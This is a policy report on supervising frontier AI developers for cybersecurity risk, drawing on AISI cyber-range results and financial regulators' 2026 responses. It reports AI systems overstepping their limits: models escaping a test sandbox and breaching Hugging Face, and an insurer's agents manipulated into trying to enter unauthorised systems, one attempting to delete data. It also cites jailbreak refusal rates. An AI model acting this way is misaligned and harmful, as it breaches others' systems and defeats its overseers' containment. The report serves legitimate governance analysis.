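# How regulators could supervise frontier AI developers for cybersecurity risk

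## What supervision is, and why AI's hacking ability raised the question

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that builds them, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. Laws differ on which companies count as frontier developers. Frontier models read and write computer code well, and during 2026 the strongest of them became able to break into computer networks with little or no human help. Governments are now deciding whether officials should continuously monitor frontier developers, which officials should do it, and what powers they would need.

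The debate uses a few terms from computer security. A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an outsider make it do something its owner does not want, such as hand over a file of passwords. An exploit is code, or a sequence of steps, that takes advantage of the flaw. A patch is a fix that the software's maker releases. A zero-day is a flaw the maker does not yet know about, so called because the maker has had zero days to write a patch.

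Much of computer security is a race to fix flaws before attackers can exploit them. Once somebody finds a flaw, the software's maker writes a patch, and every organisation running the software then has to install it. The patch itself helps attackers a little, because comparing the old code with the new shows where the flaw was. An AI model that quickly turns flaws into working exploits leaves organisations less time to install the patch. The software's maker can also use the same model to find flaws before anyone else does.

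### Supervision and its alternatives

Supervision is continuing oversight of named companies by officials who can demand information and have discretion to act on it. The practice comes from banking. *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post by Wills on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, defines supervision by two elements. The first is access to non-public information outside the normal investigation process. Supervisors can read internal documents and risk assessments, interview employees at any level, sit in on meetings and ask for more data. The second is discretion over how to respond. A supervisor who finds a problem might offer informal advice, require a change of practice, delay a product or begin formal enforcement. Supervisors need both elements, because without discretion they could not act on what they learn, and with only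 published information they would usually act late.

If a developer's internal tests show that an unfinished model can write working exploits for common office software, what happens next depends on the kind of regulation in force.

Under fixed rules, legislators or an agency state in advance what companies must do, and inspectors check whether they did it. Companies know what is required of them, and the method works well where regulators already know what good practice looks like. But if nobody foresaw a particular hacking ability when drafting the rules, a developer whose model has it can carry on without breaking any of them. Under licensing, the developer needs permission before it trains or releases the model. Officials therefore make a judgement, but only at one moment and based on what the model can do then. Under liability, courts order compensation after someone has suffered harm,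 so governments don't have to judge a new technology in advance. Liability suits cyberattacks poorly, though, because victims often cannot identify the attacker, let alone the model the attacker used, and the losses may exceed what a developer could pay.

A supervisor would learn of the test result while it was still internal, and could ask what the developer meant to do about it. But supervision is less predictable for companies. Wills concedes that they may struggle to know how to comply, and that discretion can become arbitrary. In practice, governments combine these methods. Bank supervisors license a bank and then watch it for as long as it stays open. Wills's scheme for AI would bar developers from certain activities, such as training a model above a threshold of computing power, unless they submit to supervision.

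The idea of supervising AI developers predates the current alarm about AI's hacking ability. In 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, proposed safety standards for frontier developers, registration and reporting so that governments could see what the companies were doing, and ways to secure compliance, including supervisory authorities with enforcement powers. The proposal was largely a precaution, since models at the time were poor hackers.

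Supervisory regimes differ a good deal, and four questions bring out the differences:

1. What must be monitored? It could be the dangerous abilities of a model, or a company's capacity to keep its services running. It could also be whether a developer follows its own safety framework, meaning its written account of how it assesses and limits severe risks.
2. Who is the supervisor? Candidates include financial regulators, specialist AI offices, cyber security agencies and private bodies that an industry pays for.
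3. What do developers owe the supervisor? The duties might include incident reports within a set time after a serious failure, or access to a model for testing before release.
4. What can the supervisor do when a developer falls short? The answer runs from writing a letter, through fines, to stopping a release.

A regime can be demanding on one of these and very weak on another. Detailed reporting duties are of limited use if the official who reads the reports has no power to act on them.

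### What the AI Security Institute measured

Much of the public evidence on AI hacking comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had just announced, and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Some of the tests were capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. According to AISI, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks two years before this test.

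Challenges of this kind test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines. AISI had therefore also built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must work through alone. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network and takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimated would take humans about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps over the ten attempts, and the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and performance was still improving at the cap.

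AISI concluded from this only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had been given network access. The range had no defenders, lacked common defensive tools, and did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms elsewhere. The model also failed to complete Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

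That conclusion was soon out of date, because AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview that finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be partly luck, but finishing Cooling Tower at all is stronger evidence of improvement. This is awkward for regulators because the improvement came in a new version of an existing model, without a new release to draw attention to it. An official who had licensed the model based on the first results would have been relying on outdated figures.

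By December AISI had a much harder test, Zero Energy, which simulates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had no weak route left for models to find, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explained, so a model had to discover its own way through.

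OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in all 11 runs that finished; an unrelated fault cut a twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline refers to the single best run, which cost about $50. AISI also reported that both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before.

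Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test conditions, which affect how much this result proves. Some made the task easier. AISI ran the models without the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, and nobody was watching the network or responding to the intrusion. A configuration mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but in effect they began like an attacker who already has a foothold. Other conditions made the task harder. The models had no internet access, and the network had no cloud systems or real users, which would have offered more ways in. The result supports the conclusion that a model can take over a small but carefully secured network from a foothold inside it, for less than $200, if no one intervenes. It doesn't establish how well the models would break in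 from outside or avoid detection. AISI regards the result as a lower bound on what the models can do, and plans to test attacks from outside the network separately from those that start with a foothold inside it.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also found gains on other tasks. In trials on real software and hardware, the model's success rate was 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier. OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cyber security, the highest level in its safety framework. It defines that level as the ability to find and exploit zero-days in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help, or to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. AISI judged that its results supported the rating.

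Members of the public use these models with the safeguards on. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got through, and an attacker who is refused can try again. OpenAI also monitors accounts and sets stricter limits for users it considers risky. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well these measures work together, but a supervisor with access to the company's internal records could check.

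### Incidents and attacks outside the laboratory

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into outside systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. In the best-known case, which OpenAI disclosed in July, its models escaped a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them, and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI says its models escaped a sandbox and breached Hugging Face*). A law that applied only once a developer offered a model to customers would not have covered these containment failures during testing, but an official who could see the developer's internal work might have asked beforehand how it isolated its tests.

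Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported the NCSC's finding, by 24 November, that deliberate attacks assisted by AI had grown markedly since September and had affected organisations in several sectors. The sceptics had a reasonable case before then. Observers had seen no clear rise in cyberattacks as late as September. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the public evidence on Mythos, also recorded the sceptics' argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and no catastrophe followed its launch.

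The details complicate the argument for supervising frontier developers. According to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. The attackers combined software meant for authorised security testing with either cheap open models, which anyone can download and run, or access bought from illegal resellers. A supervisor could press a developer to shut out the resellers, but could do very little about a model that an attacker has already downloaded. The NCSC says the original research that AISI saw in Zero Energy has not appeared in these attacks, so the case for supervising frontier developers rests partly on what attackers may be able to do once such abilities become cheap.

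### The value of the same models to defenders

Restricting the models also hinders defenders, who use them. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever when he launched its annual report in November. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quoted his examples: large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs a large share of the world's servers, had patched more than a thousand in one month. Horne still expected an unprecedented rise in incidents, because attackers can also find the old flaws that AI reveals.

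Safeguards against hackers also hinder legitimate security work, which often requires asking a model for exactly what an attacker would ask. Developers have responded by restricting some users less than others. In August OpenAI offered vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol, after many of them had met high refusal rates from frontier models (Axios, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026). The company currently decides whom to vet and how strictly. Vetting too strictly leaves hospitals and small software makers with weaker tools than their attackers have, but attackers get the better tools if the vetting is too loose.

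Even with equal access, attackers and defenders may not gain equally. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that attack suits automation better than defence does. An exploit either works or fails, which gives an automated system a clear signal to learn from. Defenders have no such signal and must act on live systems, where a bad patch or a mistaken firewall rule can cause the outage it was supposed to prevent. For that reason, he wrote, a human has to weigh each action and answer for it. Chismon suggested starting with low-risk work, such as having AI summarise threat intelligence for human analysts, and acknowledged that making autonomous defence safe enough to deploy remains an unsolved problem. His argument concerns defending live networks. Software makers who look for flaws in their own code before shipping it do get a fairly clear signal,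 and the gains so far are easiest to see in that work.

### Why financial authorities reacted early

The US government responded to Mythos with federal testing, export controls and plans for outside auditors. Financial authorities instead approached the problem as supervisors of the firms that such models might help someone attack.

Finance is unusually exposed, in part because its firms share so much technology. Many banks run the same operating systems and payment software and rent computing power from the same few cloud companies. Some of these technology companies are critical suppliers, meaning that so many financial firms depend on them that a failure could disrupt the whole financial system. Shared technology also means that one unpatched flaw can expose many banks at once, which is harder for the system to absorb than unrelated problems at individual banks.

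Financial firms also cannot easily shut down their systems to install a patch. A bank often needs the money arriving in the morning to make the payments it owes in the afternoon, so closing for a day causes trouble for its customers and for other banks. Supervisors use the term operational resilience for a firm's ability to keep important services running, or to restore them quickly, during a disruption. Faster discovery of flaws makes this harder, because firms have to patch more often to stay safe and each hurried patch could itself cause an outage.

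A cyberattack could also undermine confidence in banks. Banks lend out most of their deposits, often for years, but many depositors can withdraw on demand, so even a sound bank can fail if enough of them withdraw at once. If an attack locked people out of one bank or corrupted its records, customers of a second bank with the same software would have reason to move their money before learning whether it was affected. This fear is based more on ordinary bank runs than on recorded cyberattacks, but it helps explain why a central banker would consider a software flaw part of his job.

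In a letter published on 31 August 2026, Andrew Bailey addressed the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors before their meeting in Asheville, North Carolina. Bailey is the Governor of the Bank of England and chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. According to the account the FSB (2026) published with the letter, he regarded cyber risk as the most immediate concern that frontier AI raises. He asked financial firms to make sure they could respond to and recover from attacks, and stressed that the critical suppliers they share need to be resilient. He also asked governments to take steps, as a priority, to support the safe and responsible release and deployment of the models themselves.

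Financial supervisors can do much to meet the first request, because they can require banks to prepare for attacks and some can inspect the banks' suppliers. But most have no mandate over an AI developer's release of a new model. The FSB, which coordinates authorities but does not command them, promised only to look at what steps it could take within its own mandate.

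## How bank supervisors use their existing powers over banks

During 2026, financial authorities in several countries pressed the firms they already oversee to patch faster, replace old systems and rehearse for attacks, but did not supervise the AI developers themselves. They needed no new law to do this, and their inspectors already knew the banks' systems.

Supervisors do much of this work by publishing expectations, which are their views of what a well-run bank would do to comply with existing rules. An expectation isn't a rule, so a bank may comply in another way. But a bank that ignores one will probably have to explain why to officials who can inspect it, restrict its business or make it hold more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses.

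### Britain's joint statement

In May 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms behave, issued a statement on frontier AI with the Bank of England and the Treasury. They judged that current models could already hack better than a skilled human, and do it faster, more cheaply and on a larger scale. That went further than AISI's conclusion about Mythos Preview in April, but the authorities had reason to plan ahead because banks can take years to replace a computer system. The statement set out what firms should be doing in five areas.

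The first is governance. Boards and senior managers should understand the risk well enough to set the firm's direction and oversee the people who manage it. The authorities want spending and staffing to reflect the threat, and they single out old systems that their makers no longer support. These no longer get routine patches, so a flaw that an AI model finds in one may stay open until the bank replaces or isolates the system. Firms should also consider whether they have suitable insurance.

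The authorities expect firms to assess and fix vulnerabilities faster, more often and in larger numbers, with automation where appropriate. They also expect firms to triage, or decide which vulnerabilities to fix first. If a model finds hundreds in a week, the order in which staff fix them may matter as much as the speed. Firms are also expected to control the operational risks of this patching, which is difficult.

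Firms should be able to identify and monitor every outside application, code library and service connected to their networks. This includes open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. A bank that doesn't know which of its programs contain a library cannot tell whether a newly found flaw in that library affects it. Firms should also be ready for suppliers to report many flaws at once.

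Protection means reducing the number of points where an attacker could get in and limiting the damage an attacker could do through any one of them. The authorities list familiar methods: controlling who can access what, securing the network and protecting data. They also suggest that firms consider automated and AI-enabled defences that can keep up with AI-driven attacks. That suggestion is in some tension with David Chismon's later warning about autonomous defence, though the authorities ask firms only to consider such defences.

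In the last area, response and recovery, the authorities assume that some attacks will succeed. Firms should be able to restore services quickly, and the authorities refer them to effective practices that British regulators published in October 2025, before Mythos existed.

The statement is not intended to introduce new expectations, according to a note at the end. Its legal force comes from operational resilience rules that the FCA already applies alongside the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. Under those rules, a bank must identify its important services, such as customer payments, and set a limit on how long each could be interrupted before the interruption caused intolerable harm. The bank must be able to stay within those limits in severe but plausible scenarios. The rules can therefore become stricter without being amended,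 because what counts as plausible can change. If AI makes it plausible that attackers will exploit several unknown flaws in one night, a bank that has prepared for only one at a time may no longer comply.

Banks and authorities work out together which scenarios count as plausible, partly through the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, a forum that keeps a library of scenarios for firms to test themselves against. According to the FSB's consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the group added AI scenarios to this year's edition. In one, an attacker uses AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) to bypass a firm's internal controls and create staff accounts. The attacker then uses the accounts to steal data and commit fraud on a large scale.

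British regulators punish failures of resilience. In 2022 the FCA and the PRA fined TSB, a retail bank, £48.65 million over a 2018 computer migration that locked many customers out of their accounts. They fined it for breaching older, more general duties to manage risk. The regulators could not fine a bank just for ignoring the May statement, but after an outage the bank would struggle to argue that it had no warning.

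### The European Central Bank's request for action plans

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area. On 7 July, Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, sent their chief executives a letter titled *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026). The letter started a cycle that supervisors use for many kinds of risk. The supervisor makes a request, the bank assesses itself and proposes a plan, and officials review the plan and then keep checking progress.

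The request is based on the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law that requires financial firms to manage technology risk, test their systems and report serious incidents. DORA separately gives EU authorities direct oversight of critical suppliers. Buch described DORA's existing requirements as still valid and relied on them, announcing no new ones.

Each bank then had to assess without delay what the changed threat meant for it. Buch told the banks to deal promptly with weaknesses that the ECB had already identified in on-site inspections, targeted reviews and a 2024 stress test of how banks would recover from a cyberattack. The ECB can therefore compare a bank's self-assessment with its own inspectors' findings, which makes it harder for the bank to understate its weaknesses.

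The action plan was due by 31 October 2026 and had to contain specific measures, the resources for them, the people responsible and a timetable. In the short term, Buch wanted banks to protect their internet-facing systems, patch at scale, detect intrusions better and check that they were managing their suppliers properly. An annex gives more detail, for example that a bank's contracts with technology suppliers should allow for emergency fixes and that the bank remains fully accountable for work it has outsourced.

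The longer-term measures are meant to prepare banks for attackers who get past the outer defences. Banks should segment their networks so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the rest, and should replace outdated technology or put extra controls around it. They should also rehearse for fast, high-volume attacks, including scenarios that involve zero-days and the loss of a cloud service. The ECB presents most of the annex's specific actions as options to consider, so two banks could submit rather different plans and both satisfy the ECB.

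Each bank's Joint Supervisory Team, the group of ECB and national officials assigned to it, reviews the bank's plan, discusses it with the bank and monitors its progress. Buch also promised a horizontal analysis, a comparison of all the plans, and said the ECB would share the conclusions with the banks. Banks cannot make this comparison themselves because they cannot see their competitors' plans. It might show, for instance, that many banks are waiting for the same supplier to fix the same product.

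The ECB also reduced other demands on banks' time. It postponed its annual questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027, and offered to consider, case by case, adjusting inspections and the deadlines for fixing less relevant problems. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents large banks, had already thanked the ECB in its letter *Frontier AI* (2026) for offering short-term relief so that staff could concentrate on urgent fixes. Answering a supervisor's questions about security often takes up the time of staff who would otherwise be improving it, and a supervisor with discretion can take that into account.

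*ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, describes the letter as a material escalation of supervisory expectations. That seems right, even though the law has not changed. Each bank has now written a dated document that officials can measure it against. If a bank falls behind, the ECB can impose binding requirements and penalise the bank for breaching them.

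However, the plans may soon be out of date. Banks had just under four months to write them, and AISI published its Zero Energy results a month after the deadline. The follow-up therefore probably matters more than the plans.

Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026) reports that the three EU agencies for banking, insurance and securities markets are working with national authorities to clarify what they expect under existing law. The agencies intend to communicate these expectations consistently to all kinds of financial firms, not just banks.

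### Australia and the United States

On 8 May, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC, 2026) wrote to the firms it licenses. ASIC regulates financial markets and services, so the recipients included brokers and other businesses much smaller than the banks the ECB supervises. Its commissioner, Simone Constant, did not set a deadline or ask for a plan. She listed twelve steps, most of them ordinary good practice, such as identifying critical systems, reviewing who has access to them and rehearsing the response to an incident. Like the British authorities, she said the expectations were not new.

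The letter is more distinctive in its guidance on evidence. Constant told boards to look at test results, audit findings and independent checks, and not to rely only on assurances from their staff. She also asked each firm to present the letter to its board and risk committees. This takes ASIC almost no effort and creates a record that the directors knew of the risk.

In a recent case, a court ordered FIIG Securities, an investment firm that ASIC had sued over poor cyber security, to pay A$2.5 million. *The clock is at a minute to midnight* (Steenkamp, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026) points out that ASIC brought the case under the general obligations that come with a financial services licence. Constant took from the judgment that a firm's security must be demonstrably effective, and proportionate to its size and complexity. A general duty of that kind can cover AI-assisted attacks without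 mentioning AI, although a firm may learn exactly what the duty required only when a court decides. Constant also referred her readers to a letter on AI that Australia's bank supervisor, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, had itself sent to the industry.

US bank regulators have comparable tools. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation can require a bank to correct weak security because banks have a general duty to operate safely and soundly. Since 2022, a bank has had to notify its federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that it has suffered a serious computer incident. The three agencies also issued joint guidance on managing suppliers in 2023, which the Financial Stability Board cites as one basis for managing AI suppliers. The agencies confirmed in a 2021 rule that guidance does not bind banks,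 so an examiner must rely on a regulation or the general duty to compel a change.

The British, European and Australian authorities all emphasise faster patching, better control of suppliers and board involvement. They read one another's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently. The list of guidance attached to Buch's letter, for example, includes the British joint statement and advice from cyber security agencies in Australia, Canada and Singapore. The authorities differ more in what they ask firms to submit. The ECB wants a plan that its officials will review, whereas the British statement and the ASIC letter call for action but don't require firms to report what they have done.

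### The Financial Stability Board's twelve practices

These letters are mainly about attackers who use AI. The FSB has also written guidance for financial firms that use AI themselves. It proposed twelve sound practices in June 2026 and invited comments until 22 July. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the FSB published the final version on 15 October, with additions on AI agents, documentation, transparency and suppliers. The practices are voluntary, and the FSB expects large firms that use AI in critical functions to do more than small ones.

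The first four practices concern the whole organisation. The board sets the direction, named people are responsible, AI risks go into the firm's ordinary risk management, and the firm keeps adapting as the technology changes. The next six apply to each use of AI. A firm should assess how important and risky the use is, choose a suitable model, keep the data sound, understand how the system reaches its results, test and monitor its performance, and keep enough human oversight for the risk involved. The eleventh covers cyber risk and the twelfth covers outside suppliers.

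A case study in the final report shows why a firm's own AI is a security concern. According to DIGIT, a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. The consultation version recommended giving agents only the access they need for a task, which would limit the damage from such an attempt.

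The twelfth practice affects developers most directly. When a bank buys access to a model, the developer becomes its supplier, and the FSB wants the contract to give the bank rights to information, access and audit. Banks told the FSB that they often know little about a supplier's training data or how the model works. Developers publish documents describing what their models can do, but these are not written for banks and may not explain how to connect a model safely to a bank's systems. A bank that cannot learn enough should compensate, for example by testing the model more before use or using it only for unimportant tasks. If the risk is still too high, the bank may decide not to use the model.

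A bank's contract with a developer gives it rights only over the service it buys, although losing a large bank as a customer might influence the developer. An attacker can use a different model, or the same one through another account, so even a bank that used no AI would be exposed. The FSB recognised this limit. The law firm Orrick (2026) noted that the FSB did not develop the practices in its consultation version to address the risks of frontier models, although it thought some of them would help.

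### How much the authorities know about AI

Supervisors can use their powers well only if they understand what they are supervising. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* has the best available figures on this. The centre, part of the University of Cambridge's business school, worked with the Bank for International Settlements, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and others to survey 628 organisations across 151 jurisdictions. These were about 350 financial firms, more than 140 companies that sell AI, and 130 central banks and financial authorities.

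Financial authorities were well behind firms in adopting AI. National Technology News' *AI adoption by financial regulators lagging, report finds* says 40% of financial firms put themselves in one of the two most advanced stages of adoption, while 40% of authorities were still exploring the technology and only 2% had reached the top stage. Reuters' *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* puts the share of authorities with advanced adoption at two in ten. The report attributes the gap partly to competition, which gives firms a strong reason to find uses for AI quickly.

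These figures measure authorities' own use of AI, which is an imperfect guide to how well they supervise, because an official can judge how well a bank patches its software without using AI. The survey's findings on data collection are more worrying. Only 24% of the authorities collected data on how the industry was using AI, and 43% had no plans to begin within two years. Without such data, an authority would struggle to see that many of its banks had come to rely on the same model.

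The researchers collected the answers between October 2025 and January 2026, according to Fintech News Switzerland, before Anthropic announced Mythos. The figures therefore cannot show how authorities responded to Mythos, although the report appeared in April, just after the announcement, and Reuters presented it in that context. Some authorities may have changed their plans since. The respondents also rated their own progress, and a bank has more reason than a regulator to describe itself as advanced.

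Supervisors generally hold a financial firm accountable for harm from an AI system, including cyberattacks, whether the firm built the system or bought it. The indirect route depends on this principle, but the Cambridge researchers thought it would become harder to apply as systems grow more autonomous and outside companies run them. They concluded that regulators would need their own AI agents to keep up.

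### The risks of patching faster

Changing a bank's systems can cause an outage without an attack, as TSB's migration did. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, including some at airlines, hospitals and banks. A patch can do similar damage if it changes something that another program relies on. Testing the patch first on a copy of the system reduces this risk but leaves the flaw unfixed until testing is finished.

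After a meeting on 1 June, the FSB warned that patching, though important, could make matters worse if firms rushed it or did it badly, according to MLex's *Global financial watchdog raises concerns over frontier AI models* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* reports that Bailey has also said firms need to adapt how they test changes and recover from failures. ASIC likewise told firms to consider how daily patching would affect their testing and governance.

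To ease the conflict, the FSB recommends virtual patching when a bank cannot install the real fix immediately. The bank puts a filter in front of the vulnerable program to block attempts to exploit the flaw, without changing the program itself. This gives the bank time to test the fix, but the flaw remains and an attacker may get round the filter. The ECB suggests prioritising emergency changes, internet-facing systems and critical internal systems. Each bank still has to judge whether installing a given patch today is riskier than waiting until next week, and a supervisor who set a single deadline for every patch would make some of those judgements worse.

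### Whether the existing rules are enough

Even with better patching, supervising banks one at a time does not fully address the risk from suppliers they share. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (2026), the IMF argued that private firms have limited incentives to manage cyber risk adequately. A bank deciding how much to spend on security counts its own likely losses, but not those of other banks whose customers panic. Supervisors can correct for this by requiring more security than a bank would choose. They can do less about a cloud company or software maker that all the banks depend on, unless they also have powers over that company. The IMF therefore wanted a nationwide response involving government, the private sector and others.

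Even so, the authorities have a good case that their present rules are adequate for banks. Both Buch and ASIC wrote that frontier models make familiar risks faster and more frequent rather than bringing entirely new kinds. Constant added that attacks too often succeed through flaws that were already known. The NCSC's findings in November on AI-assisted attacks also support this view. If so, the most useful thing many firms could do is the work that existing rules already require. The FSB judged that established measures such as network segmentation and prompt patching can be effective even against advanced models. Because the existing rules were written for any technology, supervisors could also use them immediately. ASIC wrote to its firms about a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and a new law would have taken far longer.

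The Global Financial Markets Association, or GFMA (2026), which represents large banks and other financial firms, also welcomed the FSB's practices and considered them well suited to dealing with new or significant risks from AI. Its members have an interest in avoiding further rules, but their view of the existing ones may still be right.

This argument is persuasive about what banks should do, but it depends on attackers still relying mostly on known flaws. GPT-6.2 Astra's success against Zero Energy, where the testers had left no weak route to find, is a reason to doubt that they will. Patching cannot stop an attack through a flaw that nobody has reported, so banks would have to contain the intruder and recover quickly. Banks also cannot delay a model's release, inspect the developer's safeguards or find out that an unreleased model has escaped its test environment.

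## How Britain and the EU oversee critical technology suppliers to finance

Britain and the EU both have laws that let financial supervisors deal directly with banks' technology suppliers. Officials can demand documents from a supplier, inspect it and press it to change how it operates, but only once the authorities have formally designated it. By early December 2026 the authorities had designated cloud companies, data providers and payment specialists, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI.

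Legislators wrote both laws to guard against the failure of services that many banks share. They may not suit a company whose product can help attackers break into a bank.

### Britain's test for a critical supplier

Parliament created the British regime in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, which added a chapter on "critical third parties" to the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. The Treasury may designate a company as critical if the company serves banks, insurers, payment firms or market infrastructure such as clearing houses. It must believe that a failure or disruption of those services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it.

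The Treasury has to consider how much the services matter to activities that are essential to the economy or to financial stability, and how many and what kinds of firms use them. It does not have to consider how likely a failure is, so a supplier with an excellent record can qualify if enough depends on it. The reference to confidence widens the test, because an outage could alarm depositors even if it cost the banks little.

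Before designating a company, the Treasury must consult the FCA, the PRA and the Bank of England, notify the company in writing and consider its reply. The Treasury usually acts on the regulators' recommendation, though according to the Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)* page it can act without one. Once a company is designated, the three regulators oversee it jointly. They cannot designate companies themselves, so if they became worried about an AI developer, they would first have to persuade ministers to designate it.

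### What a British critical supplier has to do

The regulators published their rules in November 2024. The PRA's *Critical Third Parties* rules begin with six broad principles, such as acting prudently and dealing openly with regulators. Most of the other rules apply only to the supplier's "systemic" services, meaning those whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. These rules apply even if the supplier runs the service from another country, but they do not cover services that a cloud company sells to customers outside finance, such as supermarkets.

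For each systemic service, the supplier must set a maximum tolerable level of disruption and regularly test whether it could stay within that level in severe but plausible conditions. British banks do much the same for their own important services. Within 12 months of designation, the supplier must also map the people, technology and subcontractors behind each service and write a plan for handling incidents. It must rehearse the plan with a representative sample of its financial customers in that first year, and at least every two years afterwards.

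A supplier must assess, test and approve any change to a systemic service before making it, which for an AI developer would presumably include replacing one version of a model with another. The supplier must also prepare for the end of a service, so that customers can leave in an orderly way and recover their data. A bank that had built its fraud checks around one model would need that protection if the developer retired the model.

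The supplier sends the regulators an assessment of its own compliance within three months of designation and every year after that. Its financial customers receive the test results and a redacted copy of the annual assessment, which should help with banks' common complaint that suppliers tell them too little. But suppliers have a reason to rate their own compliance generously, so the reliability of these assessments depends largely on how closely officials check them.

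A supplier reports an incident in three stages. As soon as practicable, it tells the regulators and the affected firms what happened, how it is responding and how long recovery should take. It updates them when circumstances change significantly. Within a reasonable time of resolving the incident, it sends a final report on the causes and the likelihood of a repeat. The rules don't set a deadline in hours for any of these reports, whereas US banks have 36 hours to notify their regulators.

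An event is a reportable incident if it seriously disrupts a systemic service, or if it affects the supplier's operations in a way that does, or may do, serious harm to its financial customers' assets. These assets include data, but they count only if the supplier can access them because it provides the service. A cloud outage would qualify, and so would the theft of a bank's records from a supplier's servers, but the definition leaves out most of the risks that make frontier models worrying.

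### British powers, and the absence of fines

The regulators can require documents and information from a designated supplier and from connected companies, such as its parent. They can order a report from an independent expert, appoint investigators and, with a warrant, enter premises. They may ask only for what they reasonably need for their work under this regime.

The regulators can also direct a supplier to take an action or stop one. If a direction is meant to reduce a threat to the financial system, a supplier that obeys it in good faith is immune from claims for damages. In an emergency, a cloud company might otherwise hesitate to cut off an infected customer that could sue it afterwards. A direction can take effect immediately if the regulator reasonably considers that necessary, and the supplier can challenge it before a tribunal.

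If a supplier breaks the rules, the regulators can publicly censure it. They can also publish a notice that bars it from serving financial firms, bars the firms from using it, or attaches conditions to either.

The Act's chapter on critical third parties gives regulators no power to fine suppliers, and the enforcement procedures that the FCA (2024) wrote for the regime provide for public censure and disciplinary notices. The Bank of England's page on critical third parties links to a policy statement about financial penalties, but that statement covers the Bank's powers under the Act as a whole. Elsewhere in the Act, under *Recognised investment exchanges, clearing houses and CSDs* (2023), regulators may fine an exchange or a clearing house whatever amount they consider appropriate, so Parliament already had a model for fines that it could have copied.

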